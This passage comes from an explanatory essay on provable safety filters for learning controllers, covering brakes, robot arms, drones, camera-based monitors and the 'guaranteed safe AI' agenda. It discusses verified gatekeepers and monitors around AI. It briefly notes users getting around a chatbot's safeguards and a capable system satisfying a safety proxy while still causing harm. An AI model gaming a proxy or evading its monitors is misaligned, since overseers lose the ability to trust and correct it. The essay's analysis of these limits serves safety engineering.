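The shield prevented every violation. It may have made the goal harder for SARSA to reach because the car needs to build up speed near the edge of the safe set, where the shield restricts it most. By the calculation in the first section, 30 runs without a violation rule out only failure rates above about 10% per run, so most of the assurance would have to come from the theorem.

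But the experiment did not use the certified version of the method, because the researchers tuned the safety margin by hand instead of calculating it from η. They also describe the linear model as a compromise that makes the calculation possible, and do not claim that real machines behave this way. If the features fit the system badly, the confidence η no longer applies. The method also needs a safe set to start from, a finite list of actions and, when the states are continuous, a grid. The grid for MountainCar, which has only two state variables, already had 6,000 points.

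## What the proof assumes about the real machine

A model describes a machine as it was when engineers measured it, and machines wear out. Suppose the car is again 30 metres from the wall at 18 m/s, and its filter assumes brakes that deliver 6 m/s². As calculated earlier, the filter lets the car brake as gently as 3.89 m/s² for the next half second. If it does, it will then be travelling at 16.1 m/s, 21.5 metres from the wall, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop at 6 m/s². But the brakes have worn and now deliver only 5 m/s², so the car needs 25.8 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 6.6 m/s.

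The proof contains no mistake. A monitor that compares the car's motion with the model would not have helped, because the worn brakes can still deliver 3.89 m/s² and the first half second goes exactly as predicted. The fault appears only when the filter commands full braking, when it is too late to prevent the crash.

A filter that plans with 5 m/s² avoids this, because it never lets the car reach 18 m/s so close to the wall. It lowers the highest permitted speed at 30 metres from about 19.0 m/s (√360) to about 17.3 m/s (√300). In exchange for this robustness, the car is held to the lower limit on every approach, even while its brakes are new.

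### Margins for error

Engineers can treat several other assumptions the same way. Sensors have errors, so the filter should check the least favourable state that fits the measurements. Brakes also take time to respond. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of 0.14 seconds between the command and the hydraulic response on a test bench for an electric car's front brake. A car at 18 m/s travels 2.5 metres in that time. The table shows how much each margin lowers the permitted speed in the example.

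| The filter allows for | Highest permitted speed at 30 m |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.0 m/s |
| Sensor errors of up to 0.5 m and 0.2 m/s | 18.6 m/s |
| A brake delay of 0.14 s | 18.2 m/s |
| Brakes that deliver only 5 m/s² | 17.3 m/s |
| Wind that pushes the car forwards by up to 1 m/s² | 17.3 m/s |
| All four | 14.5 m/s |

The filter's calculations take time too. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual remedy. The engineer reserves a fixed time for the calculation. The filter predicts every state the machine could reach in that time and starts its check from those states. If the calculation overruns, the machine continues with its last verified plan or carries out a failsafe manoeuvre.

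Some proofs make it easy to change these margins. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used differential dynamic logic to prove that a robot avoids collisions despite bounded sensor and actuator errors. Their bounds are symbols rather than numbers, so an engineer who finds that the brakes have weakened can insert the new value without repeating the proof. But Mitsch and colleagues point out that verification cannot show whether a model is realistic.

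If the brakes may fail completely, no safety margin is large enough, because no moving car is in a safe state. The engineer has to add a second, independent brake and assume that the two never fail together. A monitor can help with faults that appear early enough. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and Arnsberger, 2016) describes a system that enters a safe state, such as standstill, when its observations contradict the assumptions of the proof. To detect the worn brakes in time, the car would have to test full braking while it still had more than enough room to stop.

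The filter is also a program, and a proof about its algorithm does not cover programming errors. Mitsch and colleagues' proof covers the algorithm and the robot's motion but not the code. They cite separate work that used a theorem prover to show that a C program correctly implements a common obstacle-avoidance algorithm. Numerical solvers are another weak point. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, object that an earlier projection filter is correct only if its optimizer finds an exact solution in the time available.

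### Conformance checking

Engineers usually take the bounds in such a model from recordings of the real machine. The model has to predict a set of possible outcomes, and for safety results to carry over, this set must contain everything the machine can do, at every time step and in every test case. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes this condition as both necessary and sufficient. Nobody can list everything a real machine can do, so in practice conformance checking tests whether the recorded behaviour lies within the predicted set.

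Lützow and colleagues build a conformant model in three steps:

1. Write down equations that predict the most likely behaviour.
2. Add uncertain terms wherever the equations may be wrong, for example to the brake pressure and the measured torque.
3. Calculate the smallest ranges for these terms that make the predicted sets contain every recording.

They recorded eight braking tests from a simulated speed of 100 km/h, with the brake cold, hot, wet or corroded. They used six of the recordings to set the model's ranges, and the model also enclosed the other two. An ordinary model fitted to the same six recordings could not represent all the conditions accurately.

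This is useful evidence, but it is not proof that the next braking will stay within the predicted set. Lützow and colleagues give a bound for the probability that it does, averaged over possible sets of recordings:

expected coverage ≥ 1 − *p* / (*n* + 1)

Here *p* is the number of ranges the program fits and *n* is the number of recordings. With six ranges and six recordings, the bound is only 14%. It takes 599 recordings to reach 99% and about six million to reach 99.9999%, so very rare behaviour is as hard to rule out as in ordinary testing. The new run must also come from the same mix of conditions as the recordings. All eight tests used the same pressure command, so the bound would not apply to a driver who pumps the brakes. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need many more tests and more varied commands.

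A filter that relies on such a model therefore has a hard guarantee about the model but only a statistical one about the machine. However many recordings fall inside the predicted set, they can't prove the model right, and a single recording outside the set refutes it.

A software update can also make a model outdated. When the researchers doubled one setting of the pressure controller, the brake pressure rose faster and left the predicted set for part of the time between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. They widened the ranges to include the new recording, which is much quicker than building a new model. If no recording of the changed machine exists yet, engineers can widen the ranges by judgement, but this gives no statistical guarantee.

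### Collisions that count as safe

Margins cannot make a robot safe from people who are determined to run into it. Most proofs therefore define safety so that the robot is responsible only for some collisions. Mitsch and colleagues distinguish four definitions:

- Static safety means that the robot never hits a stationary obstacle.
- Passive safety means that the robot is never moving when a collision happens.
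- Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid it.
- Passive orientation safety covers only the directions the robot can sense, so a collision from behind may be the other party's responsibility.

A car that stops directly in front of a lorry satisfies passive safety even if the lorry cannot avoid it. Passive friendly safety rules this out, but verifying it requires knowing how quickly others react and how hard they can brake. A lorry travelling at 20 m/s needs 60 metres to stop if its driver reacts after one second and it brakes at 5 m/s², but it may need more if the driver is looking at a phone.

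Legal safety is the corresponding idea for road traffic. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines it to mean that a vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The paper's filter checks each planned path against every lawful movement other road users could make and keeps a fallback path ready. In urban scenarios recorded from real traffic, the vehicle followed only safe paths, even when the planning program did not account for other road users. These tests were simulations, according to the researchers' university (TUM, 2020).

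The restriction to lawful behaviour is reasonable, because a car that had to be ready for any movement by anyone could hardly enter a busy street. But people run red lights, and the proof doesn't cover those cases. *SanDRA* (2025), which filters the driving decisions of a language model, likewise rules out collisions only if other road users follow the assumed rules. Estimating a passenger's chance of being hurt still requires accident statistics.

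The specification can also omit something important. In the Cruise accident described in the first section, pulling over after a side collision was meant as a safety measure, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. Krasowski notes that "never collide" is easy for people to understand but tedious to formalize, and that road safety involves many other rules. If the specification is too strict, the only action the filter can verify may be to stand still at an intersection, which is also a problem.

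### Robot arms near people

Thumm and Althoff applied a provable filter to an agent controlling a six-joint robot arm. The agent chose a new target position five times a second, while the filter checked the arm's motion 250 times a second. Before each step, the filter verified that the arm could still stop before any person could reach it. They tested it in simulation, using recorded movements of a person walking up to the table and working there.

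About 20% of the episodes without the filter included a dangerous collision, and none of the episodes with it did. In about 10% of the filtered episodes, the recorded person walked into the stationary arm, which passive safety permits. Both agents eventually reached their goals in about 65% of the episodes. In a harder task, where the person blocked the shortest path, the filtered agent learned to go around, while the unfiltered one still hit the person in about a quarter of the episodes late in training.

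The proof assumes that the system measures the person's position within a known error and that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, assumes 1.6 m/s and cites the same standard. If the robot arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, a hand can come 40 centimetres closer in that time at 2 m/s, or 32 centimetres closer at 1.6 m/s. A person's arm can exceed both speeds in a sudden movement.

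The later filter, called SARA shield, allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy is too low to cause injury. It predicts whether the robot could clamp a body part against a table or another part of itself, or whether the person could move away freely. Clamping injures people at much lower energies, so the filter slows the robot much more when clamping is possible.

Thumm and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. In the clamping tests, the arm pressed four tool shapes against a force sensor that imitated five parts of the body, with five measurements for each combination. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. In a second test, the arm struck pendulums of different weights, and the energy again stayed below the limits. Both tests checked the physical model directly, but the clamping tests did not check the tracking system, because the researchers entered the person's position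 by hand.

The arm also worked beside a person who was stacking blocks and assembling parts. It covered 94% of the path it would have covered without a filter, compared with 56% for the older method that stops before any contact. In both cases the arm followed a fixed path between two points, so this trial tested the proved filter near a real person but without a learned policy.

*SEVI* (2026) trained a real robot without a safety proof, using a learned estimate of danger and a recovery policy. The robot learned to insert a USB plug in three sessions of three hours each and had 57.1% fewer unsafe events than with a competing method. That reduction may be enough when the worst outcome is a bent plug, but the remaining events would be unacceptable if the robot could injure someone.

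### Cars and drones

Online verification on real vehicles is more than a decade old. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) report test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. Their method guarantees safety for the uncertainties and behaviours in their model.

Kochdumper and colleagues later tested a learned policy with a provable filter on an F1TENTH car, a model racing car about half a metre long. They recorded drives of the real car and used conformance checking to set the bounds on disturbances and measurement errors. They trained the policy without the filter on four simulated maps. In the real test, the car drove into an obstacle without the filter, but with the filter it avoided the obstacle and reached the goal.

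The calculation took 0.14 seconds on average. The car moved at most 7 centimetres in that time, because its commanded speed never exceeded 0.5 m/s. A car at motorway speed would travel more than 4 metres. Krasowski, a co-author, describes such hardware tests as validation that the method runs in real time. That is fair, since a successful drive on one map shows that the filter works on a real machine but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

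With the same filter, the car had no collisions in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, compared with 10 without it, and reached its goal slightly more often. By the rule from the first section, 2,000 collision-free scenarios exclude only failure rates above about 0.15%. The basic filter's proof covers only the 0.8 seconds it looks ahead in these scenarios. To guarantee safety for longer, the filter needs a failsafe planner or must end every plan at a standstill.

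Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, tried to reduce the excess caution that wide disturbance bounds cause. They flew a small quadrotor through an artificial canyon that steadily narrowed, so air reflected from the walls disturbed the drone more as it went. One version of the filter used fixed worst-case bounds, and the other predicted the bounds from the disturbances it had just measured. Each version made five flights. The target moved by 5 or 10 centimetres at most once every ten seconds, so each flight must have lasted at least about four minutes.

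In the canyon, the filter judged 63% of the network's actions safe with the predicted bounds and 25% with the fixed ones, so the network kept control for much longer and could collect more data. These figures measure how often the filter let the network act, not how safe the flights were, and the paper does not report the number of violations. The flights are also weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the network learned to imitate the backup controller instead of maximizing a reward.

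The predicted bounds weaken the guarantee because they extend only three standard deviations to each side of the predicted mean. Even if the disturbance follows a bell curve and the prediction is accurate, about 0.27% of values fall outside them. At the drone's 50 steps per second, this happens about once every seven seconds for each component of the disturbance. Such a value won't necessarily cause a crash, but the proof no longer applies when it occurs. Hadjiloizou and colleagues also exclude abrupt events, such as someone pushing the drone.

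The crashes of Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor in the airflow of a fan, described earlier, show what can happen when a bound is wrong.

### Aircraft

The best-known backup filter in service is the automatic ground collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. It involves no learned policy. The system predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre, compares that path with a stored terrain map and, if the pilot does not react in time, rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. It works like a backup policy, but it is an engineered safeguard that relies on extensive testing, and it protects the pilot only if the map is right and the aircraft can still fly the manoeuvre.

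In 2024, DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced that learned agents had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off but did not have to during the dogfights. The flights show that a learned policy can handle a demanding real machine, but the safety pilots were part of the safeguard.

A safeguard on the Boeing 737 MAX failed because its design assumed that a sensor reading was correct. The MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to losing lift, and it relied on one sensor at a time. False readings activated it repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. MCAS was neither learned nor a provable filter, but any filter that can override the operator can also replace a safe action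 with a dangerous one if its estimate of the state is wrong.

### Standards

Robot standards mostly regulate what a robot may do near people rather than how it chooses its actions. The final draft of ISO 10218-2, from 2024, allows a robot either to stop before a person can reach it or to touch the person within limits on force, pressure or energy. Thumm and Althoff designed their filter to meet the first option with any learning agent. The neural network then needs no safety proof of its own, but the filter, the sensors and the brakes have to meet the standard.

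A robot that follows the standard can still injure someone. The draft treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, but Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which heavy robots exceeded the force limits at this speed and sharp tools caused injuries. They also found no ISO limits on the force of sharp contacts. Their filter allows the ISO value of 0.49 joules when a blunt tool clamps a hand, but only 0.02 joules when the tool has an edge. They call the method certifiable because it accounts for measurement errors and delays, but this is their own assessment, not a certificate.

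ASTM International's F3269 is an aviation standard written for this kind of architecture. It describes how to place a monitor and a trusted backup around a function that is too complex to verify by conventional means. A neural network can be such a function, so the evidence for safety has to come from the monitor, the backup and the switch between them.

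## Camera input, robot foundation models and general-purpose AI

The filters described so far receive the distance to the wall as a measurement with a known error bound. A car whose only sensor is a camera has to infer this distance from images, usually with a neural network. If the network misses the wall, the filter's proof is still correct, but it applies to a road without a wall, so the filter may let the car crash.

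### A verified monitor behind an object detector

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, combine camera images with a monitor verified in differential dynamic logic, the language for physical systems from the section on shields. They first train an object detector to locate the objects that matter for safety, using synthetic images that show each object at different positions and angles. The policy then learns from the full image, while the monitor checks each proposed action using only the detected positions. If an action fails, a random safe action replaces it.

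The proof assumes that every detected position is within a distance ε of the true one. For a car with maximum braking *B* and *T* seconds between decisions, an acceleration *a* passes if

2*B*(*d* − ε) > *v*² + (*a* + *B*)(*aT*² + 2*Tv*)

where *d* is the detected distance. Take the usual car at 30 metres and 18 m/s, with *B* = 6 and *T* = 0.5. With a perfect detector it has to brake at about 3.89 m/s², as before. An error of up to 1 metre raises this to 4.58 m/s², and an error of up to 2 metres to 5.28 m/s². At 3 metres or more, no action passes.

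The researchers compared their method with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a monitor, on four simulated tasks. The table gives medians over at least four training runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, with monitor | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting objects | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
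| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Cleaning up messes | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the cleaning task, hitting an obstacle creates new messes, which the agent earns reward for removing. The reward therefore encourages violations, but the monitor prevented all of them.

This is a hard guarantee if the detector's error never exceeds ε, but nobody has proved that bound. Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild, which is fair for simple computer graphics. But on a real road, low sun or an unfamiliar object can make a detector miss an obstacle, and then no value of ε is large enough. Testing can only bound how often this happens. By the rule from the first section, 10,000 independent images without an excessive error rule out only error rates above 0.03%. At ten images a second, there could still be an excessive error every five or six minutes.

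### Spills and other failures without an equation

Some failures are easy to see but hard to write down as a set of forbidden states. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that stops a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. Nobody has a practical model of how the arm, the soft bag and the sweets interact, so the filter learns one:

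1. One network compresses the camera images into a list of numbers *z*, called the latent state. Another predicts how *z* changes after each action. Together they form a world model.
2. People label recorded images as safe or failed. A classifier ℓ(*z*) learns from these labels to output positive numbers for safe states and negative ones for failures.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm practises inside the world model and learns a safety value V, along with a policy that keeps V as high as possible.
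4. During operation, the safety policy takes over if the predicted next state has a V at or below a threshold.

The equation for V closely resembles the one for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability:

V(*z*) = min( ℓ(*z*), max_a E[V(*z*′)] )

Here *z*′ is the predicted next latent state, and the expectation E replaces the worst-case disturbance. Even an exact solution would therefore protect only against what the world model predicts on average. The world model on the real robot made a single prediction for each action, which left no allowance for disturbances.

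The first test of the approach used a simulated car with three state variables, for which the correct answer was known. Working from images, the filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe. Starting from 250 states where a collision was avoidable, its safety policy avoided a collision in 240 cases, compared with 246 for a policy that knew the true state.

In a harder simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced the share of runs with a violation from 36% to 20%, and the robot completed the task in every run without a violation. A filter based on expected cost reduced violations to 22% at its stricter setting, but the robot failed to finish the task in 70% of runs.

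For the real arm, the researchers trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which sweets spilled. They tested the filter on a policy that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet spilled. This is a clear improvement, but with only 15 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the spill rate with the filter is wide, from about 8% to 55%.

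The same filter also worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with some bags of a different brand, which were stiffer and held different sweets. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the network recognized the new bags as similar but could not predict how they would move. They state that the method has no formal safety guarantee, so the evidence for its safety comes only from experiments.

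### Filters around robot foundation models

Robot foundation models, also called vision-language-action models, are large networks that turn images and written instructions into motion. A filter can check their actions just as it checks any other policy's. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier filters that use control barrier functions to prevent collisions or enforce rules about particular objects. Such a rule might forbid holding a cup of water over a laptop.

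In *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), the barrier function can measure the distance between an ellipsoid around the robot and the perceived obstacle. This gives a hard guarantee for the geometric model if the filter always finds a permitted action. The guarantee extends to the real robot only if the obstacle is where the system perceives it to be, which is unproved here, as it is in Hunt and colleagues' method. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) and *VLPSA* (2026) address moving hazards and the safety of the robot's whole body, but modelling the robot more accurately doesn't help if the camera misses the hazard.

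Filtering can also make these models perform worse. If the filter pushes the arm sideways around a mug, the camera may show a view that was not in any of the training demonstrations, and the model's next proposals may be poor. *Intervention-Robust VLA* addresses this by training on more varied demonstrations.

A general-purpose robot also needs more rules than engineers can write in advance. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) investigates latent filters that accept a rule in ordinary language, and evaluates eleven vision-language models as judges of whether a robot has failed. This could make filters much more flexible, but a filter will not act to prevent a spill that the judge does not recognize. The safety record of such a system therefore describes observed behavior and does not prove that the system is safe.

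### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending quantitative guarantees to AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people. They argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in such systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their proposal has three components:

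- A world model predicts how the system's outputs would affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

The car example has simple versions of all three: the car's equations of motion, the rule that *d* must not fall below zero, and the induction proof. A medical adviser would need a model of the human body and a definition of good treatment.

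Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. For world models, Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, like the one that predicted the bag of sweets. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at Level 4 it is a verified simplification of the laws of physics. Specifications range from none at all to a complete account of everything people might want. A rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets is only Level 2. A strong guarantee requires the verifier to at least bound how much of the state space a finite test has left uncovered.

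### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound is correct, but it weakens quickly as *n* grows. If a system makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in a million, the bound falls to 37% after 28 hours.

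They also argue that good enough world models must be possible, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world. This argument is less convincing, because an AI can succeed with a model that covers only its own plan and that no person can read, whereas a verifier needs a trustworthy model of everything relevant to safety. A system can also do serious harm without planning reliably.

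Their last reply to this objection is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can then check the assumptions and monitor whether they hold during operation. But making assumptions explicit does not show that they are true, or that anyone can find ones strong enough for a useful proof.

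People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of predicting one. The robot arm's filter in the previous section already uses this idea by accounting for any hand movement below a certain speed. For a chatbot, the set would have to include everything a reader might do after reading an answer. A verifier that had to rule out harm in every case might reject almost any answer.

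Harm is also difficult to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers can use a measurable proxy, but a capable system may find actions that satisfy the proxy and still cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem but note that most other approaches also have to formalize what they want from an AI. They expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates disagree. They also recommend starting with narrower tasks, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

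A proof applies to a model of a system, and the real system can differ from that model. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending the proofs to cover sensors and processors, but they concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation.

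These replies make a good case for guarantees in bounded domains, but a much weaker one for guarantees about a general assistant, which would depend on world models and specifications that nobody has built yet.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest effort described here to put these ideas into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme began in 2024 with plans to demonstrate AI with guarantees in physical systems and to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

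Both plans have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision to cancel a planned phase of machine-learning research. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. His successor, Nora Ammann, set out the new direction in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million moved to software tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

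ARIA also dropped a planned second funding call for physical applications, although existing projects will run to completion. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. The agency attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so the change is not evidence that guarantees for physical machines have failed. But the programme will produce less evidence about such machines than planned.

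### What cheap proofs change

AI has made proofs much easier to write, and nobody has to trust the AI to use them. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small, verified checker rejects every invalid proof, so the AI can try again.

Proving ordinary software correct used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs show that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives their length as 180 million lines. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes in a model of one type of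 processor and operating system.

Such proofs could help show that a safety filter's code correctly implements the verified algorithm. Besides proving that the code never crashes, someone would have to specify that it brakes the car in time, which requires a model of the car.

AI can also search for the certificates that prove a controller safe. In Ammann's plan, AI finds certificates such as barrier functions and the reach-avoid supermartingales described in the section on verification, and a small, trusted program checks them. The plan divides the work this way because checking a certificate usually takes much less computation than finding one. Checking can still take days when the controller is a neural network, and better proof-writing does not by itself remove the exponential growth that makes it so slow.

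The effort needed for modelling falls much less. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who used a couple of short prompts to have an AI model formalize a software package, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not a way to establish whether the code is correct.

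With physical machines, much of the missing information has to come from measurements. An AI can quickly prove that a car is safe if its brakes deliver 6 m/s², but only a test of the brakes can show that they now deliver 5. A conformant model also needs the same number of recordings whether a person or an AI writes the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could also write world models as readable programs. This would reduce the work of writing the equations, but they expect predictive accuracy to remain one of the main difficulties.
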